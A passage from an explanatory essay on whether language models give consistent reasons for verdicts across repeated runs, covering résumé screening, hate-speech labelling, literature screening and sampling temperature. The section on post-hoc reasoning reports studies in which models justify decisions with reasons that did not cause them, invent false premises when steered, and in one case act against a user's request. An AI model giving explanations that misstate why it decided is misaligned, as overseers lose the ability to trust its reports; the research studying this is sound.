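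The pattern across the five systems fits this explanation. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library for running open models, picks the most probable token by default, according to its documentation, although a model's own settings can override this. If Chance and Chang ran the three open models this way, they repeated the same calculation three times. GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation are commercial services, and Thinking Machines found that the outputs of such services vary slightly even at temperature zero.

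Chance and Chang warn that rationale generation was nearly deterministic, so they treat the stability as a sign of how decisive a model is, not as agreement between independent attempts. The stability may not show decisiveness either, because a model at temperature zero could give two reasons almost equal probability and still print the same one three times.

In the audit, models also reused vocabulary from the prompt. The second prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity. With that prompt, "identity" was the most characteristic term in rationales for a reclaimed verdict on all three slurs, and "affectionately", which models had used unprompted, dropped out. Words from the definition even appeared in rationales for derogatory verdicts. A fixed list of reasons could similarly make rationales alike because the models repeat what is in the prompt.

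### Where similarity scores start

BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, using embeddings that take the surrounding words into account, and then combines the matches in both directions. In theory the score can run from −1 to 1. In practice it stays near the top of that range. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, estimates a floor by scoring a million pairs of random sentences, and then stretches the scale:

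rescaled score = (raw score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The software's page, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, gives an example in which the default English model's raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759. Solving the formula for the floor gives about 0.83, which is the raw score two unrelated English sentences would typically get. On the stretched scale, a raw 0.95 becomes about 0.70. These conversions apply to the slur audit only if it used the default model and raw scores, which the paper doesn't specify.

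A similarity score above 0.95 rules out unrelated text, but it doesn't rule out a changed reason. In the same audit, rationales that different models wrote for the same post had an average similarity of 0.915, or 0.911 with the second prompt, and every pair of models averaged above 0.9. These averages include posts on which the models returned opposite verdicts. One rationale might call a slur affectionate and another call it demeaning, and the pair could still score high because both discuss the same word from the same post in similar sentences.

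Other measures have quite different scales. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several models scored the same texts for qualities such as political risk and justified their scores. Average embedding similarity between different models' justifications ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, depending on the quality, and average word overlap was only 0.15 to 0.31. In *Disagreement as Data* (2026), language-model agents labelled instructional material. Pairs classed as giving different rationales for the same label still had an average similarity of 0.92, higher than any average in the first study, and pairs that agreed on both label and rationale scored about 0.95 to 0.97.

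A useful baseline must use the same measure and similar texts. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares short comments from different models, with separate runs of the same model as the baseline. It also cautions that part of the similarity comes from topic words that every model uses for a given item. For the slur audit, a researcher could compare a model's rationale for one post with its rationale for another post that contains the same slur and received the same verdict. If those pairs scored 0.94, a score of 0.95 between runs on the same post would be weak evidence that the model's stated reasons stay the same.

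### An experiment to separate wording from reasons

Pawar and colleagues still found change in about 0.7 of three positions with paraphrase removed, in short ranked lists at temperature zero. Part of that change is reordering, and the rest could be new reasons. To measure how much reasons change in ordinary rationales, a researcher would need to collect free-text and fixed-list answers from the same runs and have people sort the free text into reasons.

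She could start with 100 résumés that each contain several true grounds for rejection, and submit each one 30 times at a temperature above zero. In every run the model would return a verdict, a free-text rationale and a choice of reasons from a fixed list. Half the runs would ask for the fixed-list choice before the rationale, because a model's second answer tends to follow its first. Two people who hadn't seen the fixed-list choices would then divide each rationale into separate grounds and match them to the reasons on the list. They would also need an "other" code for reasons missing from the list, and an "unclear" code. *In the Eye of the Beholder* had to mark some pairs unclear because the explanations were too brief or generic.

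The researcher would calculate reason overlap separately for the coded rationales and the fixed-list answers, among runs with the same verdict, and compare each with its own chance baseline. The main outcomes would be easy to tell apart:

| Overlap in coded free text | Overlap in fixed-list answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Most of the change is in the wording |
| Low | High | The list hides real changes of reason |
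| Low | Low | The reasons change in either format |
| High | Low | The list forces choices that the model wouldn't otherwise make |

People can do this kind of coding reliably. For *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators independently sorted 201 explanations of sentence pairs into eight types of reasoning. Their agreement was 0.862 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator also coded 3,108 explanations for the main dataset, slightly more than the 3,000 rationales in the experiment above. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applies the same types to two other datasets and measures text similarity alongside agreement on verdicts and types of reasoning. Screening would need finer categories, however, because a missing degree and missing cloud experience could both count as "absence of mention", one of the eight types.

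Explanations for the same verdict can differ in more than their wording, so coding them by type doesn't always remove the variation. In *LiTEx*, all the explanations for an item supported the same verdict, but 613 of 1,002 items (61.2%) had explanations of more than one type. Different people wrote those explanations, so the figure doesn't predict how one model will behave across runs.

Using a language model as the coder would be cheaper but riskier. GPT-4o matched the human codes for only 58.3% of explanations in *LiTEx*, and the best of the smaller models trained for the task reached 70.2%. Newer models may well do better, but the researcher would have to check them against human coders first, because a coding error looks like a change of reason. She could estimate the error rate for any coder, human or machine, by mixing in reworded copies of a rationale and counting how often the copies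 receive different codes.

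## The view that each answer names some of several available reasons

According to a third view, a model's rationales could all be correct even if human coders confirmed that the cited reasons change from run to run. A weak application can fail for several reasons, and a short rationale has room for only some of them. If any one of the invented applicant's four weaknesses is enough for a rejection, the verdict is what philosophers call overdetermined. A rationale that cites the degree and the tenure is then correct, and so is one that cites the tenure and the cloud experience.

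On this view, the fuller explanation is the distribution of reasons across runs, meaning every reason the model cites for the file and how often it cites each one. A single rationale is one sample from that distribution. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for forecasts in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*. They had GPT-5.4 nano write nine forecasts for each of 59 basketball games and looked for cruxes, which are factual questions that the forecasts answered differently and whose answers could have changed the prediction. Cruxes extracted from a single forecast covered 28.6% of those found by comparing forecasts. Randomly shuffling the labels on the two sets would have given 37.8%, so one forecast was a poor guide to the rest.

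### What the view predicts

If each answer names some of the file's real weaknesses, every reason given across the runs should be true of the file. A model that made up a new reason each time would eventually give a false one.

Asking for every reason should also reduce the variation, because runs that list all the available reasons will list the same ones. The wording view predicts little change, since most reasons would already match once paraphrases are merged. However, some of the increase in overlap would come automatically from longer lists. If four reasons are available and two runs each pick two at random, their expected overlap is 0.389. If each picks three, they leave out the same one a quarter of the time and otherwise share two of the four, so the expected overlap is 0.625. Better evidence that the model has a set of available reasons would be lists that stop growing once they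 include every true weakness.

Finally, a model should cite weightier reasons more often. Otherwise, we could learn little from citation rates about what led to the verdict. But weight is hard to measure when each of several grounds is enough for the verdict. If the applicant had a degree, she would still be rejected for her short tenure. Removing one ground at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, while keeping one ground and removing the others would show that each is sufficient.

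### Denials with several sufficient reasons

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied cases where every reason is known. A rule system, such as the eligibility rules for public housing, denied each request, and a language model only had to explain the denial. Because the rules are explicit, a program could find every minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial, and each set counts as one reason. The study used 210 denials with at least two reasons, 30 from each of seven rule systems.

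In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which bars admission. Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. That reason was correct, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be denied again because of the home.

The study ran every prompt five times on each of twenty models, with the open models at temperature 0.8 and the commercial ones without temperature control. The default prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. On average, the 11 smaller open models gave two or more complete reasons in 43% of their explanations. The share ranged from 19% for one set of software-access rules to 76% for public housing.

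V then added a sentence telling the models to name every rule or missing permission that caused the denial. The smaller models went from citing an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6 (one reason can involve several facts). V also tested whether changing only the cited facts could reverse the denial. The share of Gemma-3-12B's explanations that passed this test rose from 23% to 84%. The five commercial models already passed 92% to 99% of the time with the default prompt. When a denial had four or more reasons, the smaller models passed only 43% of the time even when told to list them all, so their lists were still often incomplete.

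Another test used 100 requests that an invented security gateway had blocked, each for two to four reasons. V counted the complete reasons in each answer and measured how concentrated a model's answers were on one reason. The concentration score is 0 if the model cites all the reasons equally often, and 1 if it only ever cites one of them. The table shows the results when the prompt stated that the order of the rules didn't matter.

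| Model | Two or more reasons, default | Two or more reasons, told to list all | Concentration, default | Concentration if choosing evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 75% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34% | 71% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 91% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 93% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Phi-4-14B | 91% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

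Llama-3.1-8B could evidently find reasons that it usually left out, as this view predicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited the reasons almost as often when it wasn't told to list them all as when it was. But the study doesn't directly test whether asking for every reason reduces the variation between answers, because it averages the five answers to each prompt and doesn't report how much their reasons overlap.

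The models also cited some reasons more often than others. All five open models in the table most often cited the rule against writing to unknown domains. Three of them agreed on the most-cited reason for 73% to 82% of the requests on which they could be compared, while choosing evenly among the reasons would have produced about 40% agreement. The most-cited reasons stayed the same when their rules were moved to the middle of the list. But each reason was enough to block the request by itself, so the most-cited ones had no more weight in the decision than the others. A reason may be cited often only because it is striking.

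For ten of the 11 smaller models, the longer lists were also less precise, meaning that a larger share of the cited facts matched no reason for the denial. Such a fact can be true of the applicant but have played no part in the decision.

### The résumé resampling experiment

V's models explained a rule system's decisions. Macar and colleagues studied a model's own decision about whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They used Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, at temperature 0.7. Each prompt contained a job description, a résumé and one of four names, chosen to suggest a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman.

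The researchers first ran each available prompt 100 times and kept eight whose answers varied. On average, 46.3% of the answers to these prompts were yes. The experiment can therefore show which reasons influence the answer in close cases, but it doesn't measure how much reasons vary when the verdict stays the same.

They then estimated the effect of each kind of sentence in four steps:

1. The model wrote 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name.
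2. For each chain, the researchers went back to every sentence in turn and had the model write the rest again once from that point.
3. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by embedding similarity.
4. For each cluster, they calculated how much the chance of a yes changed, on average, once the model had written a sentence of that kind.

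One new ending per sentence gives little information about that sentence's effect, but averaging over a cluster of sentences gives a usable estimate. The largest effects in either direction were modest. On one résumé, the chance of an interview fell by 5.9 percentage points when the model wrote that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish. On another, it rose by 7.5 points when the model wrote that the question was only whether to interview him. On a third, mentioning experience managing teams, projects and budgets raised it by 3.6 points.

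The smaller effects are hard to interpret. The filler sentence "Okay, let's see" had effects of −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0 points on three résumés, so differences of that size may be noise. Macar and colleagues report that calling a candidate overqualified pushed the answer strongly toward no, but "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most favourable sentences for four of the eight résumés, at +1.0 to +1.3 points. Perhaps earlier remarks about seniority had already made a yes less likely.

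The experiment also shows why it's risky to infer a sentence's influence on a verdict from how often the two appear together. Chains that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the preceding text had already determined the answer.

This method would reveal much less about an applicant whom the model rejects almost every time. If an applicant starts with a 1% chance of an interview, no weakness, however serious, can lower that chance by more than one percentage point. The sentences also come from the model's chain of thought, and the rationale an applicant reads might include only a few of them.

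The results for names show that the distribution of reasons over runs does not fully explain the verdict. When only the name on a résumé changed, sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview (correlation 0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The chains of thought almost never mention race or gender as a factor. Every reason in a candidate's distribution could therefore be true even if the name influenced which reasons appeared, and an auditor would have to compare distributions for different names to detect that influence.

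### Whether the verdict comes first

According to a rival account, several reasons may be true of the file, but they don't explain the verdict, because the model reaches its verdict first and justifies it afterwards. If so, citation rates would show only which justifications the model tends to write.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the answers of five small models before the models had written any reasoning. They used a probe, a simple statistical test trained on the numbers that a model computes while reading the prompt. The probe's score is the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored at least 0.988 on tasks that involved spotting anachronisms or judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where four of the five models were more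 accurate when they wrote out their reasoning.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models, altering their internal numbers to push them towards the opposite answer. Sometimes a steered model invented a false premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Other times it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. However, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. Steering had little success on the one reasoning model they tried.

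Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. A probe predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning, and the strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered it produced an argument for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

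Another way to test the account is to interrupt the reasoning and ask for an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of reasoning, at temperature 0.6. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B kept the answer it gave before any reasoning in 68% of queries and changed it at some point in the other 32%.

These results make it risky to treat a rationale as a record of how the model decided. But the cited reasons may still have contributed to an early verdict, because the model processes the whole file before it writes anything and could already have taken the missing degree and the short tenure into account. And if it rejects a file in 99% of runs, anyone who knows that rate can predict the verdict before the reasoning starts. The steering experiments are more troubling, because the researchers know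 that they caused the new decision, yet the model justifies it on other grounds. These experiments show that a model can do this, but not how often it does so without steering.

There is also evidence that written reasoning can change the answer. Macar and colleagues gave another model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the note, then pasted longer and longer portions of them under the same questions with the note removed. The model chose the wrong answer more often as they pasted more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. They conclude that a hidden influence affects many small steps of a genuine reasoning process. Cox's team also found that replacing the reasoning with a misleading version changed more than half of the answers on anachronisms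 for every model.

So a model may have an answer early and still change it in response to argument. A résumé that the model rejects every time is probably more like the easy questions, where the answer was readable from the start, than like Macar's close cases. The rival account is therefore most plausible when verdicts are steady, which is the situation this view is meant to explain.

### Changing the file to test a reason

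A researcher can test whether the verdict depends on a cited reason by editing the file. Pawar and colleagues did this at temperature zero. To measure necessity, they changed one factor at a time and checked whether the output changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept one factor, masked or removed the other changeable factors, and checked whether the output stayed the same.

In the advisor task, the client fields that models cited most often were generally the most influential. The rank correlation between citation frequency and measured influence was 0.903 for necessity and 0.808 for sufficiency. It was lower for the risk categories, at 0.690 and 0.500. Among those categories, the models cited jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safety rules) most often, although harmful requests had more influence on both measures.

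This supports the prediction that models cite weightier reasons more often, but only across 100 different clients or prompts. It doesn't show that a model run repeatedly on one client would cite each field in proportion to its weight. Individual answers were less reliable. In 57.6% of advisor recommendations, the model left out a field with a higher necessity score than one it cited.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) supplied the fact that a model had said was missing. The candidates were possible answers to factual questions, such as films, each with a short profile. If a model ruled out a film because its profile gave no date for the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence giving one and asked again. For comparison, he replaced the added sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length.

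In about 380 cases with three small models and four options, only the missing fact switched the model's choice to the rejected candidate in 25, and only the irrelevant sentence did so in seven. With three other models the split was 10 to 6, which could easily be chance. The stated reason therefore had some effect, but in most cases supplying the fact didn't change the choice. These unchanged choices are weak evidence against the cited reasons, because a candidate with several weaknesses would still lose after one was fixed.

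### Reasons that cannot all be true

Several studies contradict the prediction that every cited reason is true of the file. In about 32% of the specific rejections in Rastogi's study, the model said a profile lacked something it contained. The study used small models to answer questions about films and people, so the rate may not apply to current models or to résumés. But a distribution with that many false reasons would explain a rejection poorly, no matter how many runs it was based on.

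Reber's forecasts also contradicted one another. A crux is a question to which two forecasts have different answers, so if it concerns a settled fact, at least one forecast is wrong about it. All nine forecasts picked the same winner in 30 of the 59 games, but forecasts that agree on the winner can still disagree about the facts. Some of the disagreement arose because the forecasts weren't all based on the same scouting reports. The number of distinct cruxes rose from four with two forecasts to 28 with nine, without leveling off. If a model kept giving new reasons for one file at this rate, a researcher couldn't tell from the runs alone whether the file had many weaknesses or the model was inventing them.

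The clearest exception to this view is the conflicting word counts in Shergadwala's experiments. A missing degree and short tenure can both be reasons for a rejection, but the same text can't have both 185 and 192 words, so together those counts show only how unreliably the model counts.

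## How steady the verdicts are

All three views assume that the verdict stays the same while the reasons change. Most verdicts do stay the same when researchers rerun models on CVs, research papers and social media posts. The verdicts that change tend to be on cases close to a cut-off, and these changes are easy to miss with only a handful of runs.

### Labels and shortlists for 572 CVs

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, assess 572 CVs from 11 occupations, seven times each. The models compared each CV with a job description by answering seven questions, such as what share of the required skills appeared in the CV, and chose each answer from a scale of levels. A formula turned the levels into a score from 0 to 100, and a CV with 50 or more counted as a fit. Both models ran at their default temperature because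 the service accepts no other value while a model is reasoning.

Of Luna's labels, 5.6% differed from its most common label for the same CV, compared with 1.7% of Sol's, so average verdict agreement was 94.4% for Luna and 98.3% for Sol. These averages don't show how many applicants were affected. Each model labelled each CV seven times, so a CV whose label changed had one, two or three minority labels. Between 13% and 39% of the CVs therefore received both labels from Luna, and between 4% and 12% received both from Sol.

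Shortlists changed much more. For each occupation, the researchers averaged every CV's seven scores, took the top five as a reference shortlist, and compared it with each run's own top five. Luna's runs left out 29.6% of the reference candidates, or about one and a half out of five, and Sol's left out 18.3%. Two single runs would probably differ more from each other than from the reference shortlist, because averaging removes much of the noise from the reference.

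Small changes in score produce both effects. The question about required skills is worth 30 points and has five levels, so a change of one level normally moves the score by 7.5 points. If rated one level lower, a CV with 51 points would drop to about 43 and lose its "fit" label, while a CV with 80 points would keep it. Ul Haq and colleagues recalculated the label changes with every whole-number cut-off from 5 to 95 and found that labels changed most often when the cut-off fell where many CVs had similar scores.

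The shortlist cut-off falls between the fifth and sixth candidates, so the score needed to make the list can change. A CV can drop off the list because a rival's score went up, even if its own score stayed the same. Ties at the cut-off were also more frequent for Luna and Sol, because they pick whole levels and so can produce only a limited set of scores.

Much of the gap, however, comes from the different denominators. The label figure is a percentage of all 572 CVs, including those far from 50 points, while the shortlist figure is a percentage of the 55 places on the 11 shortlists. Each candidate who drops out is replaced by another, so replacing 29.6% of the 55 places changes the status of about 33 CVs, or 5.7% of the total. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each model. JEV is a "decision model", which returns probabilities for preset answers and writes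 no text.

| Model | Average standard deviation of a CV's score | Labels that changed | Shortlist places that changed | CVs whose shortlist status changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% | 3.5% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

When counted per CV, Luna's shortlists were at least as steady as its labels. Sol's were about half as steady, perhaps because its scores bunched around fifth place. For a strong candidate, though, the larger percentage is the relevant one because it is the chance that a single run leaves out someone who belongs on the list.

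The study collected no rationales. But Luna's scores moved by several points while most of its labels stayed the same, so its assessments of skills or experience probably changed in many cases where the label didn't. Steady output also doesn't show that a model screens well. A second decision model, Laya, gave identical output in all seven runs, but on a separate set of labelled CVs it ranked suitable candidates above unsuitable ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

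### Repeated screening of research papers

Researchers reviewing a scientific literature first decide from titles and abstracts which papers to read in full. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, gave this task to ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking for a review about the social meaning of gaze. They ran it twice on 1,131 records, through the web interface with default settings. The two runs gave the same verdict on 1,037 records (91.7%). Of the other 94, the first run alone kept 39 and the second alone kept 55.

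The review lead later read the available full texts and judged 316 papers eligible. The first run had kept 261 of them and the second 262. Despite the similar totals, the runs disagreed on 29 eligible papers, with 14 kept only by the first run and 15 only by the second. Whether the team kept those papers depended on which run it used.

Comparing two runs with each other is a stricter test than comparing each run with the most common verdict. By that test, two runs of GPT-6 Luna would have disagreed on 7.5% to 11.2% of the CVs, which is similar to the 8.3% here.

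The records were also harder to screen than usual, because the review lead had already removed 4,160 with clearly irrelevant titles. If those had stayed in and both runs had rejected them all, agreement would have been 98.2%, with the same 94 disagreements. Verdict agreement therefore depends heavily on how many easy cases a researcher includes.

ChatGPT had instructions to give a main reason for each exclusion. Figalová and colleagues left these reasons out of their main comparison but published the screening outputs, so other researchers may be able to check how often the reasons matched when both runs excluded a paper.

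Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 12 older models at temperature zero on 518 papers from two software-engineering reviews. Each model rated each paper five times against two inclusion criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7. A paper passed if both ratings were at least 5. Agreement between runs, measured with Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. AC2 corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences in rating more than small ones.

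These figures describe the ratings, so they don't show how many verdicts changed. A change from 6 to 7 lowers the agreement, but the paper still passes, while a change from 4 to 5 can reverse the decision. The prompt also specified a number without any explanation, so the model's reasons can't be compared.

At least one steady model may have rejected every paper without screening any. In both reviews, Llama 3.2 3B had the same accuracy in all five runs, and its accuracy exactly matched that of a program that rejects every paper. A program like that would always have perfect verdict agreement.

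### Repeated labels on hate speech

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They ran each of 12 versions of the task three times at temperature 1. The versions differed in details such as whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six. The median agreement between runs was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa. If a model labels a third of the tweets as hate speech, this means that two runs give the same label to about 96% of all the tweets.

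GPT-5.4 averaged 0.93, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.46. By the same calculation, two runs of the Llama model would disagree on nearly a quarter of the tweets, so we can't assume that a model like this gives steady verdicts, whatever its reasons.

Changing the version of the task had a larger effect than rerunning it. Reiter and colleagues took each model's most common label from the three runs and compared these labels between versions. Median agreement fell to a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Across models and versions, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A verdict that never changes under one prompt might therefore change under another, equally reasonable prompt.

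In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) asked 12 open models three times whether each of 521 forum messages was hateful. Each model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, had a standard deviation of at most 0.02 across runs. As in the gaze review, individual verdicts could still have changed between runs even though the scores were similar.

The researchers did count changes to individual labels in another task, where the same models judged at temperature 1 whether claims in the messages were worth fact-checking. Depending on the model, prompt and type of message, all three runs gave the same label to between 70.1% and 99.8% of the claims. That task had three possible labels, so the range doesn't apply to the yes-or-no question about hate.

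### What a few matching verdicts prove

A few matching runs are weak evidence that the verdict on a particular case is fixed. Suppose a model has rejected an applicant, and each new run has a chance f of approving her instead. The chance that n runs all reject her is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper limit on f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a flip | 95% upper limit on the flip rate |
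|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 90 | 3% |

A model that would approve the applicant in 45% of runs could thus still reject them five times out of five. Such a misleading result is much less likely with Shergadwala's 90 runs per text than in the smaller studies.

The formula assumes that the researcher chose the verdict to test before looking at the runs. If she notes only that all five matched, whichever way they went, the evidence is weaker. A model that decided by coin flip would return five matching verdicts about 6% of the time. The formula also assumes independent runs, but runs at temperature zero largely repeat the same calculation.

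The average flip rate over many cases can be estimated more precisely than the rate for a single case. If none of 100 CVs changes its verdict in five runs, the 500 runs together put the average flip rate below about 0.6%. But one of those CVs could still have a flip rate of 45%, so the average doesn't show how steady the verdict is for any one applicant.

### Clear and borderline cases

Hida and colleagues recommend automating a decision only when every run agrees, and sending the other cases to people. They also advise checking a sample of the unanimous decisions, since a model can make the same mistake every time. The unanimity rule is sensible for screening, but keeping only unanimous cases is a poor way to choose cases for a study of reasons, because it removes most of the borderline ones.

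Suppose 80 of 100 CVs are clear, with a flip rate of 1%, and the other 20 are borderline, with a flip rate of 30%. After five runs, about 76 of the clear CVs will have unanimous verdicts, but only three or four of the borderline ones will. Keeping only the CVs with unanimous verdicts therefore reduces the borderline share from 20% to about 4%. After 30 runs, there would almost certainly be no borderline CVs left.

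Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models were worse at choosing the better-qualified candidate when two résumés were similar. They argue that when firms screen hundreds of thousands of résumés for one posting, many applicants are probably near the decision boundary. An accurate reason is most useful to these applicants, because correcting one weakness might change the verdict.

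Leaving out borderline applicants could make a model's reasons look either more or less stable. A borderline applicant's strengths and weaknesses nearly balance, so small differences between runs could change which weakness the model treats as decisive. But an applicant with four serious weaknesses is easy to reject for any of them, so the stated reason could vary there too. Someone who narrowly misses a single requirement may get the same reason every time. An average over borderline and clear cases could hide a large difference between them in either direction.

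Researchers should therefore report reason overlap separately for clear and borderline cases. They should also avoid sorting the cases with the same runs whose reasons they compare. In the example above, about 17% of the borderline CVs would be unanimous by chance and end up in the clear group. Sorting with a separate batch of runs would reduce this problem, as would sorting CVs by how far their average score lies from the cut-off. Within the borderline group, researchers still need to compare rationales for approval and rejection separately. With a flip rate of 30%, 30 runs would produce about 21 rationales for one verdict and nine for the other.

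A model's stated confidence might also help to identify close cases. In the tweet experiment, low confidence predicted which tweets' hate-speech labels would change between versions of the task, with scores ranging from 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.93 for GPT-5.4, where guessing would score 0.5. But asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets marked as offensive by 2.3 percentage points, so it is better to ask for it in separate runs.

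None of the screening and labelling studies above compared reasons across runs. The main experiments that examined reasons used very different mixes of cases. Shergadwala's judges almost never changed a verdict, while Macar and colleagues kept only résumé prompts whose answers varied.

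## How temperature and other sampling settings change the reasons

Sampling settings, mainly temperature, affect how much a model's reasons vary when the prompt and file stay the same. Lowering the temperature makes both verdicts and reasons more consistent, but the reasons have more room to change because many verdicts are already nearly certain.

### The temperature formula

If a token has the score z_i and the temperature is T, the decoder picks that token with a probability p_i proportional to exp(z_i/T):

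p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. With only two candidates, the leader's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is its lead.

Suppose "reject" scores 5 units higher than "approve". Later in the answer, the first word of a reason about the missing degree scores 0.5 units higher than the first word of a reason about short tenure.

| Temperature | Probability of "reject" | Probability of citing the degree | Chance that two runs give the same reason |
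|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.924 | 0.562 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 0.731 | 0.607 |
| 0.2 | above 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.860 |

At temperature 1, there is about a 94% chance that all ten runs would reject the applicant, but only slightly more than a 50% chance that two runs would give the same reason. At 0.2, the verdict looks unchanged, and the reason appears to stay the same across runs.

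The model's scores are the same in every row, however, with short tenure half a unit behind the degree. Lowering the temperature only makes the second reason harder to see. Ten runs would show it at least once 99% of the time at temperature 1, compared with 55% at 0.2. If 100 résumés had these same scores, an auditor who ran each one once at temperature 1 would find the degree cited for about 62 applicants and short tenure for about 38, while at temperature zero she would find the degree cited for all 100.

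In *GYROval*, a benchmark of models' cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a similar distortion in test scores. In a true-or-false example by Miller, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. That would happen if the chances of a correct answer varied across questions and were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. These chances average 2/3, but temperature zero turns every chance above 1/2 into a certainty, and three quarters of the range lies above 1/2.

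Lowering the temperature can even change which reason is most common, because temperature adjusts the probabilities of individual words, and the same reason can start with different words. Suppose one opening word for the degree has a probability of 30%, and four opening words for short tenure have 17.5% each. At temperature 1, short tenure is the stated reason in 70% of runs. At 0.2 it is the reason in 21%, and at zero it never is. The reason given at temperature zero may therefore appear in only a minority of runs at temperature 1.

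### Top-p sampling and forks in the text

Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. The decoder ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a rationale has a 50% chance of opening with the degree, 30% with short tenure, 15% with cloud experience and 5% with the employment gap. With a top-p of 0.9, the decoder keeps the first three, which total 95%, and no run can open with the gap. With a top-p of 0.5, it keeps only the degree, as it would at temperature zero. The related top-k setting keeps a fixed number of tokens.

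Temperature and top-p can combine. If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the degree to 68% and of short tenure to 25%. A top-p of 0.9 then leaves only those two. The model could still mention the gap later in the text. But a study that reports its temperature and not its top-p omits a setting that can remove reasons.

Sampling a different word can also change the reasons that follow, even if the word is unrelated to them. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that a single token can greatly alter the rest of a text, and tested this with GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. Many of the texts contained such tokens, some as trivial as a space.

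*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) compares a small Llama model with a version altered to favour common words less. On a school mathematics problem about a birthday party, the original model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the host out of its calculation. The altered version chose a different word at that point and included the host. This shows how a model could leave a reason out of its rationale after a choice of punctuation, but not how often sampling causes such omissions, because the comparison is between two versions of a model.

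### Tests at different temperatures

The closest test of how temperature affects reasons comes from road safety. In *LIFT*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on examples so that it could predict whether a truck would set off a forward collision warning on a stretch of Chinese expressway. They then gave the model trips already marked as high-risk and asked which of ten variables, such as the truck's average speed, had contributed most. The prompt included a summary of findings from 137 papers on truck safety.

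Hu's team ran this ten times at each of several temperatures from 1.0 to 0.01 and counted how often the model named each variable. At temperature 1, the counts for some variables, such as variation in the truck's speed and variation in the traffic's speed, overlapped so much that their order could change between trials. As the temperature fell, the overlap shrank and the ranking grew more stable, but the model also named fewer variables. The team chose 0.5 for their other experiments to get stable results that still included a range of variables.

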